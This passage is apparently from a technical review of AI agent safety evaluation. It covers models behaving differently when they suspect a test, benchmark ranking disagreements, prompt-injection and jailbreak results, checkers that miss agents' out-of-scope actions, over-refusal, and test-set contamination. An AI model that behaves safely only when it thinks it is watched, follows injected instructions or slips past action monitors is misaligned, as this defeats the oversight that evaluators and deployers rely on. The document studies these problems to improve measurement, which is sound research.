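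Suspecting a test can make a model more or less likely to comply with a harmful request. Abdelnabi and Salem point out in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that models may comply more readily when real consequences seem absent. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates reasoning in which the model thinks the user is testing its safety from reasoning in which it thinks the user is testing its ability to follow instructions. Qwen3-32B's compliance was 24 to 46 points higher when it thought the user was testing its ability.

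Experiments that change the prompt are also hard to interpret. Nayan and colleagues measured average compliance with HarmBench's harmful requests across 35 models. Compliance fell from 18.0% to 12.2% when they told the models that the situation was real, and to 13.2% when they said that a grader would assess the response. Because these opposite cues had almost the same effect, both may have worked as general reminders to be careful.

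Other researchers have intervened on the models' reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which a model's statement that it was being tested had little causal effect on the behavior of open-weight reasoning models. In another study it describes, such statements raised the refusal rate of the model Kimi K2.5.

Counting how often a model says it is being tested is also an incomplete measure, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open-weight models almost never voiced this recognition in agent scenarios. Asking the model directly does not solve the problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the answer does not show whether the model recognised the test while responding to the original prompt.

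The shift on ASB could therefore still come from models recognizing the test, since a threatening tool name could suggest a test, a danger or both. Test recognition is a less plausible explanation for most of GPT-5-mini's drop on MCPTox, because a longer harmless name gives no obvious sign of a test.

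## Whether scores can be used to compare models

Suppose model A refuses 80 of 100 harmful tasks and model B refuses 70. These scores show that A refuses more only if the tester gave both models the same tasks, tools and instructions and counted refusals the same way. The gap also has to be larger than chance would produce. With 100 tasks per model, the 95% interval for this ten-point gap runs from about −2 to +22 points, so a new sample of similar tasks could reverse the order. Comparing the two models task by task usually narrows the interval.

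Saying that model A is safer than model B is a broader claim than saying that it scored better on one test, because A must also rank above B on other tests of harmful behaviour. A developer who picks a model by a single published score assumes that the ranking holds on those other tests.

### The audit of four benchmarks

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues tested that assumption on up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025. They used the official code and scorers of four benchmarks (R-Judge, AgentHarm, and the prompt-injection tests InjecAgent and AgentDojo) and ran each model once per benchmark. They reported InjecAgent scores for 22 models, R-Judge scores for 21, AgentHarm scores for 19 and AgentDojo scores for only five.

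Eighteen models have scores on the first three of these. The table shows three of these models, with their ranks among the 18. Higher scores mean safer behavior, and AgentHarm safety is one minus the harm score.

| Model | R-Judge, safe records cleared | InjecAgent, attacks resisted | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
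| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 (joint 11th) | 0.89 (4th) | 0.31 (16th) |

A developer who chose by AgentHarm would pick Llama-3.1-8B, which comes last or next to last on the other two.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ models with no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A $\rho$ of +1 means the models come in the same order on both test sets, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation between the orders. Small groups of models can give extreme values. The three models in the table come in opposite orders on InjecAgent and AgentHarm, so $\rho$ is −1 for them, but it is only −0.33 across all 19 models with both scores.

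Wang and colleagues found this problem in their own data. The correlation between judging safe records to be safe on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm was −0.64 among their first seven models, but +0.02 among 18. The first figure had suggested that models that avoided harmful tasks also tended to see danger in harmless behaviour. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. The result for all 18 is also uncertain, since leaving out one developer's models at a time gave values from −0.22 to +0.39.

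A shortage of test items can't explain why the benchmarks disagree. Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items in half and found that the two halves scored the models almost identically, with a corrected correlation of at least 0.96. Each benchmark therefore ranks these models consistently, but by a different kind of behaviour. The benchmarks have different purposes, so their disagreement isn't a fault, but a score on one can't replace a score on another. The audit ran each model only once, so it can't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

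### The check against general knowledge

A safety score might mostly reflect how capable a model is. To check this, Wang and colleagues gave the models 500 questions from MMLU and 198 difficult science questions from GPQA, and combined the two results into a measure of general knowledge. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy had a correlation of +0.71 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that models judged safe had a correlation of only +0.16.

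The safety scores were compared with three outside measures after adjusting for general knowledge. This meant removing the part of each ranking that the knowledge ranking predicts, then correlating what was left.

The first outside measure was success on 40 customer-service tasks from $\tau^2$-bench. General knowledge correlated with success at +0.60, and no safety score added anything detectable. This is only weak evidence that the safety scores are unrelated to task success, because with so few models the study could reliably detect only adjusted correlations of about 0.6 or more.

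The second was how often models avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. More knowledgeable models did worse on this, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but the correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers extended the group to 40. Models with similar knowledge could also behave very differently. o3-mini avoided both harms in 99% of its decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

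The third, a jailbreak test, gave each model 50 harmful requests under three published jailbreak templates. Its adjusted correlation with AgentHarm safety was +0.72 across 19 models (95% interval +0.17 to +0.97), by far the strongest in the audit. The interval is wide because the models came from only eight developers, and Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers instead of single models. That method makes sense when models from one company share much of their training.

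Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation between them is good evidence that AgentHarm measures such compliance, but not that it measures safety in general. The correlation also depends on which models could complete AgentHarm. Two models had no valid score, and assuming both were very safe lowers the correlation to +0.46, with an interval that includes zero.

Models that refuse almost everything would score well on both tests, so Wang and colleagues also measured over-refusal with XSTest's safe prompts. Across 17 models, AgentHarm safety did not correlate with over-refusal ($\rho = -0.01$). This is evidence against indiscriminate refusal as the explanation, but 17 models are too few to rule it out.

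### The study of twelve newer models

The audit followed a similar check by Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They tested twelve newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which measures how often agents break constraints to meet a performance target. The table gives the rate of unsafe behaviour for three of the models.

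| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Kendall's $W$ measures how closely several rankings agree. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical, and four unrelated rankings give about 0.25 on average. For the eleven models with complete results, Li and colleagues report a $W$ of 0.10 ($p = 0.94$), which is no better than chance.

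Some of the four rankings, however, do little to separate the models. In InjecAgent's 50 cases, no attack succeeded against ten of the eleven models, even though Li and colleagues had chosen its harder setting because most models scored near zero on the basic one. On AgentHarm, also with 50 tasks per model, only Grok 4.20 clearly differs from the rest. The 95% intervals of the other ten all overlap, from GPT-5.4 at 4% (1% to 13%) to Kimi K2.5 at 20% (11% to 33%).

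Scores on chat safety tests also bunch near the top. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on one set of 1,000 hostile prompts. The small gap between scores of 0.957 and 0.999 is the difference between about 43 unsafe answers and one. A statistical model that weights each prompt by how well it separates safer models from less safe ones could still distinguish between these models.

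The AgentDojo results are harder to explain. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed every injection in AgentDojo and none in InjecAgent, though both benchmarks test the same kind of resistance. They conclude that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, and note that the models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's environments. But a scoring error that affected every environment would also produce similar rankings. They calculate attack success as one minus a security score, so if that score actually recorded successful attacks, the three models resisted every injection in AgentDojo.

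This possibility affects the study's main result. Recalculating $W$ from the published scores, with a correction for ties, gives about 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises it to about 0.56, which would be moderate agreement. The audit by Wang and colleagues is the stronger evidence that rankings differ between benchmarks, because it doesn't rely on AgentDojo.

### Failing at a harmful task without refusing it

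AgentHarm's main score does not distinguish between an agent that refuses a harmful task and one that tries it and fails. Wang and colleagues used a Gemini model to identify refusals in their AgentHarm runs. Across 19 models, the refusal rate had a correlation of 0.69 with AgentHarm safety, and the two measures ranked the models in a similar but not identical order.

Very weak models can score almost as well on safety as strong ones. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on matched pairs of tasks, one that looks risky but is permitted and one that looks routine but is forbidden. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, avoided unsafe actions on 78.7% of the forbidden tasks, compared with 82.2% for the much more capable DeepSeek V4 Flash. But over the whole test set, which adds easy permitted tasks and openly harmful ones, SmolLM3 handled only 2.6% of tasks correctly, compared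 with 65.1% for DeepSeek. Properly refusing a forbidden task could count as handling it correctly, so SmolLM3 probably avoided unsafe actions mostly because it failed at the tasks.

A low refusal rate doesn't imply a high rate of successful harm. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares language models with scientific agents built on them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of harmful requests and gave a successful harmful answer to 2.7%. In an agent called DrugAgent, the same model explicitly refused only 8.7% and gave a successful harmful answer to 1.3%. The harmful success rates are nearly equal, even though the refusal rates alone would suggest that the model is much less safe in DrugAgent. The study detected refusals by keywords, so some of the apparent drop in refusals may be a change in wording.

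Separating refusal from failure doesn't always change the ranking of models. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, classes a blanket refusal as "incapable" rather than safe when the agent could clearly have completed the task safely. Counting all 233 of these cases as safe refusals left the order of the 13 models almost unchanged ($\rho = 0.995$).

### The same model in different harnesses

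AgentBoundary also includes five results that show the effect of the harness. The tasks and benchmark tools were the same throughout.

| System | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 28.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 55.9% | 83.6% |
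| DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek Harness | 45.6% | 94.3% |

GPT-5.5 completed 8.5 points more of the permitted tasks in OpenClaw than in Codex. With 1,000 pairs of tasks, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Yang, Mi and colleagues attribute it to OpenClaw's design, which pushes the model to keep using tools until it has finished, whereas Codex gives it a policy for coding work. The safety scores differ by only 0.6 points, which is too little to rank the two harnesses.

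DeepSeek V4 Pro's place in the safety ranking depends on whether it is tested alone or in its own harness. Gemini 3.5 Flash, tested alone, handled 91.2% of the forbidden tasks safely. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below that when tested alone and above it in its own harness, where its completion rate on permitted tasks was also about ten percentage points lower.

No standard correction could remove these effects, because some harnesses raise refusal rates and others lower them. DrugAgent lowered GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate, but another scientific agent, CACTUS, raised GPT-5.2's. Under an automated jailbreak attack on 50 requests, GPT-5.2 refused 10% when run alone and 40% in CACTUS, and the attack's success rate fell from 56% to 36%. A developer who plans to use a particular harness therefore has to test candidate models in it.

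### Products that judge their own agents' actions

Comparing whole products adds another difficulty, because each product's checker judges only the actions its own agent proposes. In tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, Claude Code's checker missed 54% of 24 actions and Codex's missed 93% of 84. The two sets of actions were different, and Codex's may have been harder to judge.

Miss rates also understate the difference in results. Codex let through 78 out-of-scope actions, six times as many as Claude Code's 13. Its miss rate was only 1.7 times as high, but its agent also submitted 3.5 times as many out-of-scope actions. Someone choosing a product cares about the total, while an engineer choosing a checker needs the miss rate on comparable actions.

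Even the totals aren't fully comparable, because they include only actions that a product sends to its checker. Qwen Code sends every shell command, for example, while Codex sends commands that would change something. A product that exempts more from checking will appear to have fewer out-of-scope actions.

Replaying recorded actions gives every checker the same cases. Nine models judged the recorded actions under one procedure, and on the original requests they missed between 29% and 87% of the out-of-scope actions. The model and setting that best separated out-of-scope actions from authorised ones still missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the authorised ones. This is a fair comparison of judgement on these actions, but 84 of the 143 out-of-scope actions came from Codex, so the result depends heavily on the kinds of mistake Codex makes.

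A replay also ends once the checker gives its verdict, so it can show which checker is better on a fixed set of actions, but not which product will do less damage.

A checker can also give different verdicts on the same action when it is run again. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Its miss rate ranged from 42% to 67% with no change in the product or the cases, so a ten-point difference between two checkers on a set this small is little evidence that one is better.

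### What developers report about their own models

Developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, increasingly cover agents. Anthropic reports both refusals of malicious requests and help with legitimate ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers tests in Claude Code and computer use, run without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Of the models evaluated, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often and helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks (dual-use work serves both defenders and attackers).

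Both results together suggest that Opus 5.5 is more willing to help with security work of every kind, although its refusal rate alone makes it look like the least safe model in the group. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cyber-related cases in Claude Code, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1's refusal rates on malicious agent tasks as comparable to those of recent Claude models.

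OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different measure, the rate of "safe completion", which is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions do not break OpenAI's policies. A model can complete a request safely without refusing it, for example by helping with only the harmless part, so this rate can't be compared with Anthropic's refusal rates. The agent cases resemble difficult examples from OpenAI's production data. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol on harmful agent requests, such as requests for help with fraud or planning violence. The system card also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones than its predecessors, but it presents this comparison as part of its general safety tests, not its agent tests.

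Difficult cases can favour the newest model. OpenAI built its main production benchmarks around cases that existing models were not yet handling well, which puts those models at a disadvantage. For similar reasons, it expected lower refusal rates from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on its jailbreak prompts, because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

OpenAI also warns against comparing most scores across its own system cards, because its policies, graders and test data change. The figures for an older model may come from a later version of that model than the one OpenAI originally reported on. OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluations also differ in usage policy, tasks and harness, so they can't show which company's model refuses more malicious agent tasks. The two companies' results are closest to being comparable on prompt injection, where both also report results from external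 tests.

Independent testers can give every model the same cases. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) reports results for eight models from US companies on 20 offensive security challenges, with five attempts at each. GPT-5.2 refused in 62% of its runs, while six models refused in 5% or less, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which never refused. These results support the claim that GPT-5.2 refuses more on these challenges. But only 13 of its refusals came after it had recognised that the target was a production system, so most were not responses to the evidence the challenges were meant to test.

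The ranking may not hold for other kinds of harm. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests on protected data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls far more often than GPT-5.2 did.

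## Contamination from training and tuning on test items

A refusal or block rate predicts performance on new cases only if nobody has trained or tuned the system on the test cases or on similar material. Such training or tuning can raise scores unusually easily on test sets of harmful requests, because every item has the same right answer. A model only has to recognise a leaked request and refuse it, whereas with a leaked maths problem it would have to remember the solution.

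Suppose a model refuses a share $r$ of the harmful requests it has never seen, and always refuses the share $c$ of the test items that it recognises. The measured refusal rate is then

$$R = c + (1-c)\,r.$$

If $r$ is 60% and the model recognises half the test items, the measured rate is 80%, although the model handles new requests no better. Adding benign items doesn't necessarily reveal the problem, because a model can also learn to accept the published benign ones. It would then score well on both refusal and over-refusal without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

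### Published test items in training data

To limit contamination, Andriushchenko and colleagues split AgentHarm's tasks into 10% for tuning, 60% for a public final test and 30% kept private. They also put a canary string in the public repository, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and remove them from training data. They run the private tasks only on their own deployment of the models, which doesn't share the inputs with the models' developers.

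If a later model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, contamination is a likely reason. The comparison can detect only large effects, though, because both sets are small. The private set's 132 tasks are four versions each of about 33 base tasks, and the public test set has about 66 base tasks. If a model responds the same way to all four versions of a task and refuses around 80% of tasks, a gap of up to 17 points could be due to chance.

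A model that has memorised the public tasks could lower its harm score just by recognising the requests and refusing them, which requires no knowledge of the grading criteria. Andriushchenko and colleagues doubt that memorising the tasks would help much, because the grading criteria are more complex than a question followed by its answer. This is a good argument about completing the tasks, but it doesn't apply to refusing them.

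A canary string works only if developers filter for it and every copy of the data keeps it. Another account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts a copy of AgentHarm. TS-Bench also repeats AgentHarm's requests inside its recorded steps. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes such copying as normal for new benchmarks. According to the paper, even a set with restricted access can reach training data indirectly, for example when developers train one model on the outputs of another.

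The malicious-code sets have even less protection. Young and Moody found that none of the thirteen restricts access, requires researchers to register, or has a documented policy for taking material down. Any of them could therefore be in a model's training data, though easy access doesn't show that they are.

Direct evidence of leakage is stronger for general benchmarks than for safety sets. When researchers evaluated GPT-3 in 2020, they flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as contaminated. The closest equivalent for safety is *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten safety classifiers on chat prompts rather than tool calls, using 1,300 published prompts and 145 that Young wrote. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate classifier overall, scored 91.0% on the published prompts and 33.8% on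 the new ones.

The published prompts include 500 harmless ones, and the new prompts include only 10. A classifier that lets almost everything through therefore scores higher on the published prompts, whether or not it has seen them. The last two columns of the table remove this effect. They are calculated from the published accuracy figures and are ranges because Young doesn't report results on the 10 harmless new prompts separately.

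| Classifier | Accuracy, published prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, published | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard's 26-point drop in accuracy almost disappears, so the mix of prompts seems to explain it. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard still do far worse on the new harmful prompts. Contamination is one possible reason, but the new prompts are also harder. Most of the published prompts are openly harmful, while many of the new ones hide the harmful aim behind a business or research purpose. Young acknowledges that he can't prove contamination and that the gap could come from this difference in style.

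Searching the training data for test items can give firmer evidence, but outsiders rarely have access to the training data of commercial models. A search method that finds exact copies may also miss paraphrases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a result that holds only for the method and access used, not as evidence that the training data is clean.

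### Training and test cases from the same source

If a checker's training cases come from the same source as the test, it can gain an unfair advantage without having seen any test item. Cases from one source tend to share wording, format and labelling rules, and a checker can learn these instead of learning to recognise attacks.

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a classifier's accuracy was 100% when the test set was a random tenth of the data. It fell to 75.5% when the test set consisted mostly of three attack types that the researchers had left out of training. In the random split, 70.1% of test items shared their first 50 characters with a training item.

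Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect across 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. He trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models and tested them in two ways. The usual way draws training and test items from the same datasets. The stricter way trains on all but one dataset, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 with the usual method and 0.912 with the stricter one. Across the four models compared, the gap between the two methods ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

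Accuracy fell far more on some datasets than on others. It dropped from 99.5% to 79.4% on one collection of attempts to extract a password, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another dataset. Results on unseen data also depended on the underlying model. Without training on InjecAgent's attacks, the classifier built on Llama detected 98.9% of them, while the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier that recognises one of these datasets can label its prompts correctly. Fomin showed that the datasets are easy to recognise, since another classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. He does not attribute the whole gap to such shortcuts, because removing the ones he had identified changed AUROC by only 0.1 points. Leaving a dataset out of training may also remove the only examples of a particular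 kind of attack, so part of the gap probably comes from a lack of relevant training data.

The same question arises for TS-Guard, the checker that Mou and colleagues trained and tested on TS-Bench. About 69% of its training steps came from three of the ten scenarios in Agent Security Bench (ASB): academic search, autonomous driving and system administration. The test used the other seven, along with AgentHarm and AgentDojo.

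The table compares TS-Guard's accuracy with that of the best other checker on each set. It includes the strict and loose scoring of controversial steps, as well as three-way scoring, which requires the exact label. Only three other models could give three-way ratings.

| Source of test steps | TS-Guard, strict | Best other checker, strict | Lead in points, strict | Lead, loose | Lead, three-way |
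|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 94.97% | 65.84% | +29.1 | +7.7 | +31.7 |
| AgentDojo | 91.72% | 79.65% | +12.1 | +0.3 | +3.6 |
| AgentHarm | 84.81% | 81.53% | +3.3 | −14.6 | +21.8 |

TS-Guard's lead is largest on ASB under all three scorings, which is consistent with an advantage from shared sources. The ASB training and test steps both come from GPT-4o runs and follow the same labelling rule. Strict scoring counts controversial steps as unsafe, so it treats every call to one of the benchmark's attack tools as unsafe. A checker that has learned to recognise these tools in three scenarios has an advantage in the other seven.

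This pattern suggests, but does not prove, that the ASB score is inflated. The other checkers had more room for improvement on ASB than on AgentHarm. TS-Guard also improved on AgentDojo, which it had never trained on. Its strict accuracy was higher than that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was built from, by 47.8 points on AgentDojo and 42.9 on ASB. At least some of what it learned must therefore apply beyond ASB.

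Mou and colleagues checked for overlap by converting each item's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finding the training item most similar to each test item. The maximum similarity is 1, and they treated anything below 0.9 as no leakage. When they compared the instructions in the two parts of ASB, 99.99% of test items fell below 0.9, and the average similarity to the nearest training item was 0.807. The average was 0.787 between AgentHarm and AgentAlign, the other source of training data. They conclude that the overlap is negligible.

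Their check is good evidence that the test contains few near-copies of training items, but it compared instructions and tool descriptions, so it can't rule out an advantage from learning ASB's labelling rule or the structure of its attacks. Training TS-Guard without any ASB data and measuring how much of its lead remained, as in Fomin's stricter test, would be more informative. The published variations of TS-Guard changed the training method and the reward but not the data sources.

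Other overlap checks have a similar limit. *HARC* (2026), a paper on a safety training method, reports that the training data for one of its comparison models shared topics with the attack benchmarks but no exact prompts. This rules out verbatim copying, but a model can still benefit from practising on the same topics. Whether that counts as contamination depends on how the test will be used. Training on fraud requests is a legitimate way to teach a model to refuse them, but it makes the score a poor guide to how the model responds to kinds of harm that the training didn't cover.

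### Tuning on the reported cases

A developer can also fit a checker to a test set without training on it, by trying several designs and keeping the one that scores best. Anthropic describes doing something close to this with the 52 real overeager actions it uses to report auto mode's miss rates. It tuned the quick first stage to catch more of these actions than the second stage does. It also used the set to decide what the classifier should see, and found that including the agent's messages and the tool outputs made performance worse.

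This is the clearest case of contamination among the published results for checkers, because Anthropic describes the tuning. The size of the effect is unknown. The first stage's 6.6% miss rate is more doubtful than the full pipeline's 17%, because Anthropic adjusted the first stage against the same actions. The 17% could also be too low, because the choice of input affects both stages.

An invented example shows how much selection alone can matter with so few cases. Suppose a developer compares ten designs, each with a true miss rate of 17%. On 52 cases, chance moves each measured rate by a standard deviation of

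$$\sqrt{\frac{0.17 \times 0.83}{52}} \approx 5.2 \text{ points}.$$

If the designs' errors are independent, the best of the ten will on average have a measured miss rate about 1.5 standard deviations below the true rate, at roughly 9%. The developer would appear to have halved the misses without improving anything. Real designs tend to fail on the same cases, which makes the effect smaller. Anthropic doesn't report how many designs it compared. Even without selection, the 95% interval for nine misses out of 52 is about 9% to 30%.

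The usual protection is to tune on one set and report results on another. AgentHarm's 10% validation split is for this, and Andriushchenko and colleagues ask users to save the public test set for a final evaluation. Splitting Anthropic's 52 actions this way would leave too few in either part, which may be why the company did not do it. Anthropic plans to keep expanding the set.

### Learning how evaluations are designed

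A model's score may improve even if its training data contains no test items or similar cases. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026), Deckenbach, Puerto, Geiping and Abdelnabi kept the benchmarks fixed and changed the model. According to a summary by Karamchandani and colleagues, models trained on documents about how safety evaluations work scored better on safety benchmarks, even without any explicit mention of benchmarking.

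This is experimental evidence that knowledge about testing can raise safety scores. The researchers gave the models these documents deliberately, so the result doesn't show how much ordinary training raises scores in the same way. Ordinary training could do so, because papers describing safety tests are public and developers train models on large amounts of public text. Canary strings in the test files would not prevent this, and a search for copied items would not detect it.

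The higher scores have two plausible explanations. A model that knows how tests are built may recognise them more easily and behave more cautiously when it does. Alternatively, the model may learn from the documents what counts as harmful, which could make it safer in ordinary use too. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test whether the improvement carries over to tasks that don't resemble a safety test.

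### Held-out tests by outside companies

Developers can't train or tune on test cases that are kept secret from them. Apollo Research's retest of auto mode relied on this secrecy. Its attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. In response to the attacks it was shown, Anthropic mainly gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public.

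On the attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old miss rate was $m$, the new one is therefore about

$$0.5\,m + 0.02\,(1-m).$$

For an old miss rate of 12%, this gives a new rate of 7.8%, close to the 7% Anthropic reports for the shared and held-back attacks together. If the same proportions held on an easier set where the old version missed less than about 4% of attacks, the new version would do worse overall. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the retest, so part of the improvement could come from blocking more calls of every kind.

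The result supports Anthropic's conclusion that its changes protect against more than the attacks it was shown. But the same company made both the shared and the held-back attacks, so they may share methods and style, as ASB's scenarios do. Held-back attacks from a different company would better test whether the improvement generalises.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run a prompt injection test. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each run ten times. Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so it left that model out of the results to ensure that every model tested would face unfamiliar attacks.

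| System | Attack success with the product's checks | Attack success without them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

These results are hard to attribute to tuning on the test, because Anthropic did not have the scenarios. They are weak evidence about auto mode itself, though, since the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. No attack succeeded in 720 attempts, but the true success rate could be as high as 0.4% even if those attempts were independent. Ten runs of one scenario are likely to end the same way, and if they always did, the true rate could be as high as about 4%, based on 72 scenarios.

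A held-out set can also lose its value through use. Trajectory Labs ran its scenarios in the public versions of Claude Code and Codex, which normally send text to their developers' servers. There is no evidence that either developer trained on these scenarios, but a tester who reuses them can be less sure that the models haven't seen them. Andriushchenko and colleagues avoid this problem by running AgentHarm's private tasks on their own deployment, but testers can't do this with a product that runs only through its developer's servers.

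## How well the test sets represent real use

A test set has good coverage if it includes the kinds of harm that occur in real use. It matches real prevalence if those harms also appear in realistic proportions, relative to each other and to harmless calls. AgentHarm, with ten tasks in each of 11 categories, is designed for coverage. The equal split is a design choice, since users presumably ask agents for help with fraud more often than with terrorism.

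Coverage is enough for finding weaknesses, but estimating a deployed checker's overall miss rate takes both. If harm of kind $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the dangerous calls in real use, and the checker misses a share $m_k$ of those calls, its overall miss rate is

$$M = \sum_k w_k m_k.$$

The miss rate $m_k$ is unknown for any kind of danger the test set doesn't cover, and the weights $w_k$ are unknown unless we know how common each kind is in real use. For example, Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions and 5.7% of attempts to send private data out. If these were the only dangers, the overall miss rate would be about 16% if nine-tenths of the real cases were overeager actions, but about 7% if only one-tenth were.

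### Measuring coverage with SafeAudit

Nobody can list every unsafe thing an agent might do, so coverage has no absolute measure. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, propose a relative measure called SafeAudit. It treats a danger as covered if a safety rule derived from the benchmark is enough to prevent it. The procedure has three steps:

1. A language model reads each case in the benchmark and writes a rule, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT", that would prevent the unsafe behaviour. The researchers keep a small group of rules that together deal with all the benchmark's cases, which takes 7 to 20 rules per environment.
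2. A language model reads the descriptions of the environment's tools and thinks of 25 ways in which an ordinary series of calls could go wrong. It then turns each of these into 20 test cases.
3. The agent attempts the 500 new cases with one of the rules added to its instructions. An LLM judge removes the cases that the agent now handles safely, and the rest go on to the next rule. The share still unsafe after the last rule is the "uncovered rate".

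In one example, a user asks the agent to forward a financial report to the "billing head". The contact search returns both an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends the report to whichever is listed first. Rules developed from a benchmark of openly suspicious requests might not prevent this.

For each benchmark, the table shows the average uncovered rate over four environments, calculated from the published results. Agent-SafetyBench and Agent Security Bench are different test sets.

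| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered. The average over all 12 environments and three models is 31%, but AgentHarm leaves less than 20% uncovered in every environment and for every model, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every benchmark.

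The uncovered rate also depends on which generator writes the new cases. SafeAudit instructs the generating model to discard patterns that simple rules would block. In the health environment, with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 70% of SafeAudit's cases remained unsafe, compared with 20% and 22% of the cases from two other generators. SafeAudit is therefore good evidence that the benchmarks have gaps, and it gives examples, but the uncovered rate doesn't measure the share of real dangers that a benchmark misses.

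The uncovered rate also depends on the agent. On five Agent-SafetyBench environments, it was 7% to 13% for GPT-5 and 28% to 46% for Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rate partly to its ability to apply the rules to unfamiliar cases, so the rate reflects the agent's skill as well as the benchmark's coverage. The main results come from models released in 2024, and the follow-up tests include none from 2026.

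The LLM judge adds uncertainty. It is 91.5% accurate on this kind of judgement. Replacing it with GPT-4.1 lowered the uncovered rate for email from 56% to 46% and raised the rate for banking from 38% to 44%. Random errors should have little effect on these rates, because a case counts only if the judge labels it unsafe under every rule. Consistent errors would still affect them, and could explain a good part of a rate as low as GPT-5's.

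A case that the rules don't handle may still be a familiar kind of danger. The researchers therefore had a language model classify each case by how the fault arises, at what stage it occurs, and what distinguishes the right action from the wrong one. By this stricter test, they estimated the share of new patterns at about 11%.

### Harms that few test sets include

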